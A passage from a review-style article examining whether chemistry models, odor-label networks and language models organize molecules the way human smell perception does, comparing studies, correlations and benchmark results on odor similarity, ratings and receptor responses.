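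The critics were writing about the 2017 DREAM contest, and later results weaken part of their case. Lee and colleagues' model used no receptor data but still matched a typical panelist on new molecules. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* reports that the model's odor map also predicts receptor and brain responses in animals, so some of what the model learned from human descriptions must overlap with what receptors detect. Imitating receptors also did not give DeepNose a clear lead in accuracy.

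The objection is stronger as a criticism of how well the network explains smell. Lee and colleagues concede that their network is not a biologically plausible model of smell. The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein praised the work in Scientific American's *AI Predicts What Chemicals Will Smell like to a Human* but said it doesn't give "much of a deeper sense of how things are working".

The odor map is weakest on musks from different chemical classes, mirror-image molecules and mixtures. In each case, the odor depends on receptor behavior that a graph of atoms and bonds doesn't show. A model that agrees with people on familiar kinds of molecules could therefore still fail on unfamiliar ones, where it groups molecules on a different basis than the nose does.

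### What the labels contribute

Asifa Majid, who led the study of Jahai odor words, points out in Scientific American that the odor map depends on words, unlike standard color space, and that categories don't always translate exactly from one language to another. Joel Mainland, who helped create the map, expects it to apply elsewhere because he thinks the model has learned something fundamental about how smells are organized. Researchers could test this by training the same network on Jahai descriptions. If it learned them as well as the English ones, that would show that both vocabularies follow chemical structure, but it wouldn't explain why a learner should prefer one to the other.

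The network, trained on experts' English odor labels, predicted what 323 new molecules smell like. If the experts had assigned their words at random, the network could have memorized its training examples but could not have made these predictions. Human odor categories can therefore be learned from molecular structure, at least in part.

Researchers could also train the same kind of network to use a molecule's structure to predict its boiling point, its solubility in water, or whether it attracts mosquitoes. Each time, the network would probably learn a different map and do well on new molecules. The principal odor map sorts molecules by how they smell to humans because people supplied those labels, so its success is not evidence that a machine would find the same categories without them.

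## Models trained on molecules without any odor labels

MoLFormer never received any odor labels, so arranging molecules as people do would be evidence of convergence. Two teams have tested this and seem to disagree. Taleb and colleagues call its representations "highly aligned" with human smell perception, but Huang and Sun found that its distances between molecules barely matched distances based on people's ratings.

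The results conflict less than they appear to. Both teams found weak agreement on the ratings they had in common. The strong agreement comes from similarity judgments, many of which involve mixtures, so shared ingredients may explain part of it.

### Learning by filling in gaps

MoLFormer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its developers trained it on SMILES strings from large chemical databases such as PubChem and ZINC. They hid some of the symbols in each string, and the network had to predict them from the rest.

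Methyl acetate, for example, is CC(=O)OC in SMILES. The letters are atoms, the equals sign is a double bond, and the parentheses enclose a branch. Suppose the first O is hidden. A carbon or sulfur atom could also form a double bond there, but oxygen is far more common in that position, so a well-trained network gives it a high probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/m) Σ log P(tᵢ | visible symbols)

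where t₁ to t_m are the hidden symbols. If the network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.9, that symbol adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the symbol adds 2.3.

The network keeps a list of numbers for every symbol, and each layer updates these lists with information from the other symbols in the string. To fill gaps well, it has to learn which atoms can bond, where rings close and which groups tend to occur together. Training rewards it for representing two musks with different structures similarly only if that helps it fill gaps.

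### High scores on similarity, low scores on ratings

Taleb and colleagues tested similarity without fitting anything to human answers. They averaged MoLFormer's 768 numbers over the ingredients of each mixture and used the cosine of the angle between two averages as the model's similarity score. These scores correlated with people's judgments at 0.64 for 359 pairs from Snitz and colleagues and 0.66 for 195 pairs from Ravia and colleagues.

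To predict ratings, the researchers reduced the 768 numbers to the 20 directions in which molecules varied most. They then fitted a linear model for each descriptor and tested it on held-out molecules. The ratings came from Keller and Vosshall and from Sagar and colleagues, who had three people rate 160 odorants. For expert descriptors, the researchers fitted yes-or-no classifiers in the same way.

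They compared MoLFormer with OpenPOM, which learned from odor labels, and with 15 of the 21 chemical properties in Snitz and colleagues' angle measure.

| Test | MoLFormer | OpenPOM | 15 chemical properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, Snitz data | 0.64 | About the same | Significantly lower |
| Similarity, Ravia data | 0.66 | About the same | Significantly lower |
| Ratings, Keller and Vosshall | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
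| Ratings, Sagar and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Expert descriptors | Second | Best | Third |

The chemical properties were a weak baseline for similarity because the team's software failed to compute six of the 21, and the team ignored how strong each ingredient smelled. In Ravia and colleagues' own study, the full measure, which weights ingredients by strength, reached 0.76 on new molecules. That measure had the advantage of properties selected using human judgments, and it was tested on different pairs, but the result makes it hard to claim that MoLFormer captures similarity better than ordinary chemistry does. The team's comparison also lacks molecular fingerprints, the most natural baseline for a model that learns from chemical structure alone.

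Taleb and colleagues attribute the models' low scores on ratings partly to noise. They treat 0.28, the correlation between one person's ratings and the group average in Keller and Vosshall's data, as a ceiling for the models. But the models were predicting the average of 55 people's ratings, and the Spearman-Brown formula puts the ceiling for that at roughly 0.9. Noise therefore can't explain most of the gap between a score of 0.20 and a good score.

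They also suggest that MoLFormer does better on similarity because fixed descriptors introduce a language bias that direct comparisons avoid. That may be true of the human data, but OpenPOM learned from descriptors and still matched MoLFormer on similarity, so learning from descriptors doesn't seem to have distorted its distances between molecules.

### Low scores on distances between single molecules

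Huang and Sun tested MoLFormer on single molecules, using RSA to compare its distances with those in their human space of intensity, pleasantness and familiarity. They also tested ChemBERTa, another transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of SMILES strings. The table gives their results with 95 percent intervals.

| Representation | Keller and Vosshall, 476 molecules | Bierling and colleagues, 73 molecules |
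|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer | 0.019 (−0.009 to 0.061) | 0.116 (0.050 to 0.258) |
| ChemBERTa | 0.022 (−0.001 to 0.059) | 0.127 (0.065 to 0.272) |
| 217 chemical properties | 0.039 (0.028 to 0.063) | 0.033 (0.016 to 0.146) |
| Molecular fingerprints | 0.056 (0.022 to 0.104) | 0.158 (0.086 to 0.299) |

Fingerprints scored highest in both datasets, but the intervals overlap too much to show that fingerprints are better. Neither transformer in the table consistently outperformed conventional chemical features. Noisy ratings probably don't explain the low scores, since random halves of the participants agreed closely.

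Huang and Sun also tested whether MoLFormer improved predictions from conventional chemistry. They fitted one model to the chemical properties and fingerprints, and another to the same inputs plus MoLFormer's numbers. In Keller and Vosshall's data, the average error in predicting intensity for held-out molecules was 13.37 points out of 100 with or without MoLFormer. In the German data, adding MoLFormer raised the error from 9.73 to 10.11.

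Both intervals are wide. In the first dataset, the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 1.9 points to a loss of 1.4. A second method, a random forest, did slightly worse with MoLFormer in both datasets. When the baseline left out the fingerprints, MoLFormer seemed to reduce the error slightly (by 0.16 and 0.90 points), but the intervals again included zero. This apparent benefit disappeared when the fingerprints were included, which suggests that they already contain most of MoLFormer's useful information.

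They also predicted ratings of two-part mixtures whose ingredients were absent from training. Adding MoLFormer to the chemical properties reduced the error for intensity from 0.440 to 0.323 but raised it for pleasantness from 0.600 to 0.625. ChemBERTa helped more with pleasantness than with intensity. With only 20 test mixtures, none of these differences clearly differs from zero.

### Why the scores differ so much

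Both teams tested MoLFormer on Keller and Vosshall's data. Taleb and colleagues got a correlation of 0.20 from fitted predictions, and Huang and Sun got 0.019 from raw distances. The second number looks ten times worse, but correlations between distances are naturally lower than correlations between ratings. If predicted and real ratings correlate at r and follow a joint normal distribution, the squared differences between molecules correlate at

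corr( (x₁ − x₂)², (y₁ − y₂)² ) = r²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the predictions for two molecules, and y₁ and y₂ are their real ratings. A correlation of 0.20 between ratings corresponds to about 0.04 between distances, which is inside Huang and Sun's interval for MoLFormer. The rule also works reasonably well for people. The squared correlations between the New York and German ratings on the three scales average 0.29, and the measured agreement between the two studies' distances was 0.331.

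So the two teams' results on this dataset are compatible. The comparison is approximate, because the 0.20 is an average over all the descriptors and the distances use just three scales. Fitting also gave the first team an advantage, since a fitted model can ignore directions unrelated to smell.

MoLFormer's scores of 0.64 and 0.66 on similarity still need explaining. One possible reason is that direct judgments of similarity measure something that the three scales miss. If a lemon smell and a rose smell were equally strong, pleasant and familiar, they would occupy the same point in Huang and Sun's space, and a model that correctly separated them would be scored lower for it. Intensity is another problem because it depends on how much of a substance people smell, which a SMILES string doesn't include.

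The choice of three scales can't be the whole explanation, because Taleb and colleagues predicted all of Keller and Vosshall's descriptors, including qualities such as "fruit" and "garlic", and the average correlation was still only 0.20. However, the team may have lost some odor information when it reduced 768 numbers to 20. A full test would require direct similarity judgments for many pairs of the same single molecules, which neither study has.

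The choice of pairs could also matter. Huang and Sun used all 113,050 pairs that the 476 molecules form, so their score depends mainly on how the model orders pairs that are not much alike. Taleb and colleagues used a few hundred pairs that earlier researchers had chosen. If chosen pairs range from nearly identical to completely different, a model can get a high correlation by separating the extremes.

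The second DREAM contest shows how much the mix of pairs can affect a score. In *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances*, Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026) tested a joint model on 46 pairs of mixtures. Some pairs were random, some were designed by hand to smell alike, and others were similar according to the angle measure. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.57 across all 46 pairs, but at only 0.45 for the random pairs and 0.38 for each of the other two types, so part of the overall score came from differences between the types. Nobody has reported the same breakdown for MoLFormer, but researchers could easily calculate it from the existing data.

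### Mixtures with ingredients in common

Shared ingredients offer another explanation. Taleb and colleagues represent a mixture by the average of its ingredients, so two mixtures with the same ingredients get similar representations even if the model knows nothing about smell. Imagine giving every molecule a list of random numbers in place of MoLFormer's. If mixture A has n_A ingredients, mixture B has n_B, and they share s, the expected cosine between their averages is about

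cos(A, B) ≈ s / √(n_A · n_B)

Their appendix lists the ingredients of 28 mixtures from the Ravia data. One has ten ingredients, another has nine, and they share five. If each ingredient were represented by random numbers, this pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.53, while a pair with no ingredients in common would have one of about 0. People would presumably also find the first pair more alike.

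Such overlaps are common in the list. The 28 mixtures use 86 molecules, and 79 of these occur in more than one mixture. The mixtures form two groups of 14, and no molecule appears in both groups. Within the groups, 103 of the 182 possible pairs share at least one molecule. If people mostly compared mixtures from the same group, then shared molecules helped MoLFormer in more than half of these comparisons, regardless of what it had learned.

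Nobody has reported how much of the 0.66 comes from this, but a study of food gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) took a database of the airborne molecules found in about 1,200 foods and had a language model describe how each food smells (*Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*). The number of molecules two foods shared, adjusted for the length of each food's list, had a correlation of 0.29 with the similarity of their descriptions. MoLFormer, OpenPOM, the expert odor labels and conventional chemical properties all scored between 0.24 and 0.35 without further training.

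In that study, MoLFormer did about as well as a method that used no chemical information. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers had chemical features for only about 2,400 of the 8,500 molecules. The target also came from a language model, so no person smelled anything for the test.

Pashakhanloo and Murthy found that chemistry contributed something. They shuffled the chemical features among the molecules, so methyl acetate, for example, might get camphor's features in every food that contained it. Foods that shared molecules still shared features, but the features no longer described the right molecules. All four representations scored higher with the correct features than with shuffled ones. The same test on the Snitz and Ravia mixtures would show how much of MoLFormer's score depends on chemistry and how much on shared ingredients.

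The food data are also evidence on whether odor categories reflect which molecules occur together in nature. Foods with similar molecules tend to have similar smell descriptions (0.29), as one would expect if they do. But people know that oranges and lemons are related, and a language model could describe their smells similarly for that reason alone. The ingredient lists are also incomplete and don't include amounts.

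### Odor information in a space that odor doesn't organize

MoLFormer's representation clearly contains some information about smell, since linear classifiers fitted to it predicted expert descriptors better than classifiers fitted to the 15 chemical properties. But fingerprints, which weren't designed with smell in mind, also support good predictions.

Any model that represents sulfur atoms, for example, makes "garlic" easy to predict. The whole space would be organized by odor only if differences that affect smell separated molecules more than differences that don't. Huang and Sun's low scores are evidence against this, at least for the three scales they used.

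One result from Taleb and colleagues suggests more organization. They repeated the similarity test on each of MoLFormer's layers and found that agreement with people increased with depth. Over the same layers, the chemical properties became harder to predict from the angle measure. They compare this to vision networks, in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to objects. On that reading, the network gradually replaces simple chemical facts with something closer to what people perceive.

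The trend deserves a follow-up, but it has other possible explanations. For example, the deeper layers might represent whole molecules instead of individual symbols. That would make averages over ingredients more meaningful even if the layers had no connection to smell. If the layers became more like human perception, their agreement with distances based on Keller and Vosshall's ratings should also rise with depth. Huang and Sun used only the model's final output, so their results don't show whether it does.

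Another experiment by Taleb and colleagues casts doubt on the similarity test itself. They trained MoLFormer further on the GoodScents-Leffingwell odor labels, which should have brought its space closer to human perception. The new version scored about the same as the original on similarity and slightly worse on ratings. If training on thousands of odor labels doesn't change a model's similarity score, a high score is poor evidence that the model's space is organized by smell. Another possible explanation is that the original MoLFormer was already close to the best possible score, but this seems unlikely, since the measure from Ravia and colleagues did much better in its own study.

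The DREAM results, by contrast, suggest that odor labels add something that chemistry-based features lack, even when the task is to judge similarity. Satarifard and colleagues found that the best entries relied heavily on features from models trained on odor descriptors. When they rebuilt their joint model with only those features, its correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.61 on the test pairs, and the rebuilt model reached 0.54 on 50 new pairs. The test set is small, though, and all of these models also learned from human similarity judgments.

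### Adding three-dimensional shape

A model might fail to find odor categories because its input leaves out information that the nose uses. *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Uni-Mol2, which learns from the three-dimensional positions of atoms as well as the bonds between them. The researchers trained it further on the GoodScents-Leffingwell odor labels, so the results are not evidence of convergence. The results do show whether information about shape is enough to predict odor differences that flat structures don't capture.

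On held-out molecules, Uni-Mol2 scored 0.899 at ranking molecules by descriptor, compared with 0.888 for OpenPOM. A version with about twice as many parameters did no better. The more revealing test used 11 pairs of mirror-image molecules. OpenPOM necessarily made identical predictions for both molecules in each pair, but Uni-Mol2's predictions differed in all 11.

The differences were mostly unrelated to smell. In 34 cases, experts had applied a descriptor to one molecule of a pair but not to its mirror image. Uni-Mol2 gave the higher probability to the correct molecule in 19 of them, and guessing would get about 17. It had the information needed to distinguish the two forms, and thousands of labeled molecules, but still could not reliably predict which form had which smell. This result is plausible if the difference in smell depends on the shapes of human receptors, which the model never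 received as input.

Han and colleagues also trained simple models on similarity judgments, using averages of Uni-Mol2's numbers for each mixture. On held-out pairs, the best correlations were about 0.67 for two Snitz datasets but only 0.42 for the Ravia data. The Ravia result is odd because this model had both odor labels and similarity training, while MoLFormer got 0.66 without either. The teams seem to have used different parts of the Ravia data, since Han and colleagues describe theirs as coming from a discrimination test. Ravia scores are therefore not directly comparable between papers.

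*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that MIST, another large chemistry model, predicts odors more accurately than the median expert rater, and that its outputs form a sensible hierarchy with groups of fruity and savory scents. The hierarchy comes from the model's scores for named scents, so MIST did not find the structure of smell entirely by itself. Odor labels supplied the categories, and the model only had to learn how they relate to one another.

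### What smell receptors respond to

If human odor categories depend on receptors, a chemistry model might still organize molecules by how receptors respond to them. McConachie, Duniec and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation of Chemical Foundation Models Generates Effective Odorant Representations*, tested eight pretrained chemistry models, including a version of ChemBERTa, on receptor data from insects and mammals. Without changing the models, they used the models' representations to predict how strongly each receptor would respond to each odorant.

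The main dataset covers 50 receptors of the malaria mosquito and 110 odorants. In the most accurate setup, which also included information about each receptor, ChemBERTa's representation explained 70 percent of the variation in responses, and a standard set of chemical properties explained 72 percent. The other pretrained models did about as well, and results for fruit flies and mammals led to the same conclusion. McConachie and colleagues also compared the representations directly and found that most contained much the same information as the standard properties.

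Even random numbers explained 59 percent. The test odorants also appeared in the training data with other receptors, so a method that only recognized an odorant could reuse what it had learned about it. Shared ingredients allow the same kind of shortcut in the mixture tests. When the researchers held out whole odorants, predictions from the unchanged ChemBERTa representation were worse on average than guessing the mean response of the test odorants.

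The researchers then trained ChemBERTa further on the receptor responses. Its representation moved closer to the response pattern of the mosquito's smell cells and further from most of the conventional chemical properties. Accuracy on the main test hardly changed, and on new odorants the model still explained only about 5 percent of the variation on average, with large differences between test sets. The shift in the representation, which required data from the receptors, shows that pretraining on molecules had not already organized it the way the receptors do.

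## Language models that learn about smell from text

A language model cannot smell, but it learns from a large amount of writing about smells, including recipes, perfume reviews and chemistry papers. It therefore gets less direct human guidance about smell than the principal odor map, which was trained on expert labels, but more than MoLFormer, which had none. A general language model isn't trained to organize smells, but its data already contains human odor categories, so its agreement with people mainly shows how much writing conveys about perception.

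### How much text conveys about other senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The models received only written specifications, such as the code that web pages use for a color, along with three pairs that people had already rated. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

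| Sense | What the models compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones of different volume | 0.89 |
| Color | 14 colors | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavors, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The three senses with the highest scores have a numerical physical scale, so a model could do well just by comparing numbers. For pitch, the models also rated two notes as especially similar when they were exactly an octave apart, as Western listeners do, and they could have learned this from writing about music. Taste and timbre have no obvious number to compare, so the models had to rely on what people have written. The consonant score is harder to interpret because agreement between two halves of the human raters was only 0.46.

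Marjieh and colleagues didn't test smell. Like taste, smell has no simple scale, so it might score closer to taste than to pitch. They treat their results as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, since a better model might extract more.

Language models also learn the categories of particular languages from text. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same color codes with Russian instructions, it divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do.

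Xu and colleagues compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts. According to Makri and colleagues' summary, agreement was highest for features that involve neither the senses nor movement, lower for sensory features and minimal for motor features. Training on images as well as text improved the sensory scores but not the motor scores.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that language models' ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense mostly follow human patterns, and that larger models come closer. But a model could correctly rate "vinegar" as evoking smell without being able to identify which other smells are like it.

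### Similarity between odor names

In 1985 Andrew Dravnieks published odor profiles from more than 100 panelists, who rated how well each of 146 descriptors fit each odorant. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, had GPT-4o-mini rate the similarity of all 12,720 pairs of 160 odor names from this collection. Its scores correlated with the distances between the human profiles at 0.332. Agreement with the human profiles rose with model size across three sizes of another model, Gemma 3. All four models are small, so larger ones would probably do better.

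The correlation of 0.332 is about twice the best score in Huang and Sun's audit of chemistry models, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Dravnieks profiles consist of words, which favors a model trained on words.

Another study suggests that this advantage matters. In *Investigating the relation between Semantic Space and Olfactory Perceptions using Language Models*, Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues compared several generations of models with three sets of human ratings: the Dravnieks collection, ratings of odor pairs that people had smelled, and ratings of odor pairs that people had only imagined. ChatGPT's answers resembled how people imagine odors rather than how they perceive them. The full study appeared in 2025 and included GPT-4o. According to Makri and colleagues, GPT-4o did especially well when the human similarity ratings came from judgments of words.

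Someone who imagines the smells of lemon and lime can use the knowledge that both are citrus fruits, which is also common in text, but someone who sniffs two unlabeled vials has to go by the smells. A language model can therefore closely match people's judgments of imagined smells, but that match is little evidence about how people judge smells they sniff.

Words can also appear together for reasons unrelated to similarity. *From meaning to perception* (2022) describes word embeddings (lists of numbers based on which words appear near a given word) built only from language about smell. The five notes closest to musk were amber, jasmine, sandalwood, bergamot and mandarin. Bergamot and mandarin are citrus and smell nothing like musk, but perfumers often combine them with it. The study also found that the nearest neighbors in these embeddings overlapped little with those in embeddings from general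 text, though more than chance would produce.

The result can depend on how researchers question the model. In a workshop paper, *LLM Inference to obtain large-scale olfactory data*, Harada and colleagues report that a model's written descriptions of odors varied in wording, and that the similarities derived from them didn't match the similarity scores the model gave. Better prompts reduced the inconsistency. A language model may therefore not have one fixed arrangement of smells to compare with the human one.

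### Guessing a scent from a description

*Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model on descriptions from people who were smelling something. Forty people sniffed essential oils and extracts and described them aloud without naming them. An OpenAI embedding model turned each description into 3,072 numbers, as it had for short catalogue entries on 20 scents. The system then guessed the scent whose entry was closest to the description. If the guess was wrong, the person could add to the description and the system would guess again, for up to three guesses in total.

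The system had three guesses per round and found the right scent in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5 percent. Three random guesses among 20 scents would succeed about 15 percent of the time, so the descriptions helped, but not much. In another task, people described how the target differed from a scent the system already knew. The system succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, but it had five guesses, and five random guesses would succeed about 25 percent of the time. In both tasks, it beat chance by about 12.5 percentage points.

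The system identified lemon in all four lemon rounds of the first task but never identified rosemary in either task. In the second task, more than a fifth of the system's 648 guesses were peppermint.

These results don't cleanly measure what the model knows about smell. The catalogue entry for rosemary gave the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number but didn't describe its smell. People also find smells hard to describe, so a fair standard for the model would be how often other people could pick the scent from the same descriptions.

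The type of embedding may also be part of the problem. Mascart and colleagues tested two general-purpose sentence-embedding models on descriptions of the same molecules from different trade sources. Two descriptions of the same molecule were hardly closer together than descriptions of two random molecules. The 20 descriptions nearest to a given one included the other description of the same molecule only 38 percent of the time.

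They then trained the models further to place descriptions of the same molecule close together. The success rate rose to 64 percent on molecules held out of this training. The general models had evidently been grouping the sentences mostly by content unrelated to smell. Like MoLFormer, they contained information about odor but didn't organize their representations around it. The improvement required thousands of pairs of human odor descriptions.

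### A thousand questions about smell

The Olfactory Perception benchmark from Makri and colleagues has 1,010 questions with known answers. The researchers tested 21 language model configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately, and didn't allow web searches. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting did best, averaging 64.4 percent over eight tasks.

| Task | Questions | Best overall model | Random guessing |
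|---|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule have a smell? | 175 | 92.0% | 50% |
| Choose its main descriptor from four | 175 | 77.7% | 25% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of two is more pleasant? | 175 | 74.3% | 50% |
| Choose a smell's source from its molecules | 30 | 80.0% | 25% |
| Which human receptors respond? | 80 | 51.1% | Varies |
| Choose all fitting descriptors from 138 | 100 | 38.9% | Varies |
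| How similar are two mixtures, on four levels? | 100 | 26.0% | 25% |

The receptor task and the 138-descriptor task give partial credit. The scores come from models that were current in early 2026, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Their makers have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher.

The model did well at matching a list of molecules to mango, coffee or bread, because chemists have published many such lists. It did no better than guessing when judging how similar two mixtures smell. No other configuration exceeded 35 percent, and the highest of 21 scores on only 100 questions is probably partly luck. The category scores somewhat understate the models' ability, since the Claude models called most pairs "slightly dissimilar". When the models rated similarity on a numerical scale, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at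 about 0.35.

The errors show that the models relied on how many molecules two mixtures had in common. They were right about 85 percent of the time when similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules, but almost never when similar-smelling mixtures shared few. The same shortcut may also explain part of MoLFormer's high score on mixtures.

### Why names work better than structures

Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with compound names and once with the compounds' structures in SMILES. Scores were higher with names in all 21 configurations, by about 7 percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 gained the most, rising from 33.8 to 52.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 2.4 points.

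Text that mentions vanillin often mentions vanilla nearby, but few people write a SMILES string in a sentence about smell. If the models reasoned from structure, they should do about as well with SMILES strings as with names, since the strings in the benchmark specify the whole molecule, including its handedness. Their better performance with names suggests that they mostly recall what people have written about a compound.

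The comparison between names and SMILES is imperfect, because many chemical names also describe structure. A chemist can tell from the name "ethyl butanoate" that the molecule is an ester and so probably smells fruity. Models could therefore do better with names partly because names present the chemistry in a more readable form. A small gap between the two scores is also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 Pro kept over 95 percent of its score when it received SMILES, which might mean that it can reason about structure, or that it recognizes the molecule from the string and then recalls facts about it.

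Other results fit the recall explanation. Longer reasoning raised scores by at most about 2 points, although it helps a great deal on chemistry tests. Models that lacked facts about smell would show this pattern, since reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Their knowledge of receptors is also patchy. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores on the task overall, but in the 24 cases where one particular receptor variant was a correct answer, GPT-5.2 Pro chose it 19 times and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

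Mascart and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.3 the connection between molecular structure and smell through examples in its prompt. They gave it up to 1,000 SMILES strings paired with human odor descriptions and asked it to describe the smell of new molecules. Its descriptions stopped improving after about 50 examples.

The cleanest test would use newly made molecules whose smell nobody has described. A model couldn't have learned their smells from the literature, so any correct predictions would have to be based on molecular structure.

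### Learning about molecules from descriptions of food

People write far more about the smell of coffee than about the smell of any single molecule in it. Pashakhanloo and Murthy made use of this by studying foods. They had Llama 3.1, a small language model, describe each food's smell in ten adjectives. They tested existing chemical features and also trained their own method to predict how similar two foods' descriptions were.

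The method gives every molecule a list of numbers, e_a, which starts out random. A food m that contains n_m molecules gets the average of their lists, and the angle between two averages gives the similarity of the foods:

z_m = (1/n_m) Σ e_a

similarity(m, n) = cos(z_m, z_n)

Training adjusts the lists until these similarities match the similarities between the descriptions as closely as possible. The method uses no information about chemical structure. If one leafy vegetable contains hexenol, another contains hexenal, and the model describes both as green and grassy, training can move the lists for the two molecules closer together, even though a count of shared molecules would treat them as unrelated.

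| How the method compares two foods | Correlation on held-out foods |
|---|---|
| Molecules in common | 0.292 |
| Molecules in common, with a learned weight for each | 0.368 |
| Learned list of numbers for each molecule | 0.545 |

The correlation was still 0.432 for pairs of foods with no molecule in common, so the method had learned that different molecules can play similar roles. The language models in the benchmark did not account for this in their answers about mixtures.

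But the correlation of 0.545 measures how well molecules predict what Llama writes about foods, and part of that has little to do with smell. Molecules predicted embeddings of the foods' names about as well as they predicted the smell descriptions. A list of molecules can show whether a food is a cheese or a citrus fruit, and a language model can then describe its smell from general knowledge. The smell and taste descriptions were also very similar, with an adjusted correlation of 0.81. For roasted pistachio, Llama used "rich", "buttery", "nutty" and "earthy" for both.

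A comparison with human odor labels gives better evidence that the method learned something about smell. Pashakhanloo and Murthy used the 600 to 700 molecules that were common enough in their foods and had labels in the GoodScents-Leffingwell collection. The learned distances between molecules matched the distances between their labels better than chance. Smell and taste descriptions produced a better match than food names did, so the match didn't come only from the identity of the foods.

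The match is only partial. It rose to 0.57 for the 20 molecules whose positions changed least when the researchers repeated the training, but that is weak evidence about the hundreds of others. Many molecules always occur with the same other molecules, so the method can't tell which of them is responsible for a smell. The labels may not be a fully independent check either, since Llama's training text might include some of the trade descriptions they are based on.

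### From text back to the nose

Researchers can also test a language model's knowledge of smell with real scents. In *AromaGen*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model short descriptions of 12 scent ingredients, such as citrus oils, vinegar and sandalwood. They asked it to choose proportions that would imitate a target such as orange, bacon or blue cheese. A device worn around the neck released the ingredients in rapid alternation, and blindfolded participants compared the result with the real thing.

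Participants smelled the target and then chose the closest match from the model's imitation and two unrelated smells. They picked the imitation in 63.7 percent of trials, compared with 33.3 percent expected from guessing. For recipes that human experts made with the same 12 ingredients, the rate was 69.6 percent. When the model also had access to earlier recipes that people had rated, the rate was 70.8 percent. The differences among the three rates were not statistically significant.

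The model had thus learned enough from text to produce a recognizable smell. The standard was low, though, because an imitation of orange only has to smell roughly like orange to be told apart from garlic. Participants rated how similar each imitation was to its target on a scale from 1 to 7, and the unaided model's recipes averaged 3.77. The experts' recipes averaged 3.79, so the limited set of ingredients probably lowered both scores.

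The studies suggest that language models can learn from text what people often write down about smell, including which sources smell alike, which kinds of compound smell sulfurous or fruity, and which smells people like. Models can learn much less from text about how a mixture smells when that can't be guessed from its ingredients, or about how two unlabeled smells compare. In *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, Majid points out that English speakers have few words for odors and seldom talk about them, so English text may be an especially poor source.

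Makri and colleagues translated their 138-descriptor task into 21 languages to test whether other languages add anything. The models did best in English on average. For one model, DeepSeek, combining answers from all the languages raised the score to 0.828, compared with 0.778 for Germanic languages alone and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that different languages contribute different knowledge about smell. But combining more answers also averages out random errors, so 21 attempts in English might have helped as well.

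The test also couldn't reveal categories that English lacks, because GPT-5.2 had translated the descriptors from an English list. The Jahai word that covers blood, raw fish and raw meat has no counterpart on such a list. A language model could learn that category only if its training text included enough Jahai or enough explanations of the word.

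## Comparisons with animal brains and with metabolism

Animals don't use odor words, so studying their brains can help test whether human odor categories come only from language and culture. If mice and mosquitoes group smells roughly as people do, the categories probably reflect something that isn't specific to humans. That could be chemistry, receptors inherited from a common ancestor, or a pattern in nature that many species have evolved to detect.

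### A human odor map tested on other species

*Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, by Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023), tests how well the principal odor map predicts other species' responses to smells. The network behind the map was trained only on human odor descriptions, and the team left it unchanged. They collected 16 datasets, three from people, two from mice and 11 from insects. Some record the activity of receptors or brain cells, and others record behavior, such as whether fruit flies approach a smell in a maze or whether mosquitoes refuse to feed through a scented membrane.

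For most datasets, the researchers trained one random forest on the map's 256 numbers and another on conventional chemical properties, then tested both on held-out molecules. They put the results on a common scale:

yes-or-no outcomes: index = 100 × (AUC − 0.5)

measured amounts: index = 100 × R²

AUC is how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, and R² is the share of variation the model explains. The map did at least as well as the chemical properties on nearly all the datasets. The insect results are surprising because insects and humans have evolved separately for about 500 million years and their smell receptors arose independently.

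The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The main chart shows only the difference between the two scores, so a small gain over a poor score looks the same as a small gain over a good one. The printed formula also gives a perfect model only 50 points on yes-or-no tasks, although the scale is supposed to run to 100. If the team used that formula, gains on those tasks look half as large as they should.

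The map had no consistent advantage on tasks unrelated to smell, such as predicting a molecule's solubility in water, its electronic properties or its side effects as a drug. It did significantly worse than the chemical properties at predicting what binds to five receptors that help the gut sense chemicals, including those for serotonin and dopamine. The team found a similar pattern when they used only molecules from the map's own training set, so the difference depends on the task and not just on the kind of molecule. These results are good evidence that the map isn't just a better all-purpose description of chemistry.

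### Molecules a few reactions apart

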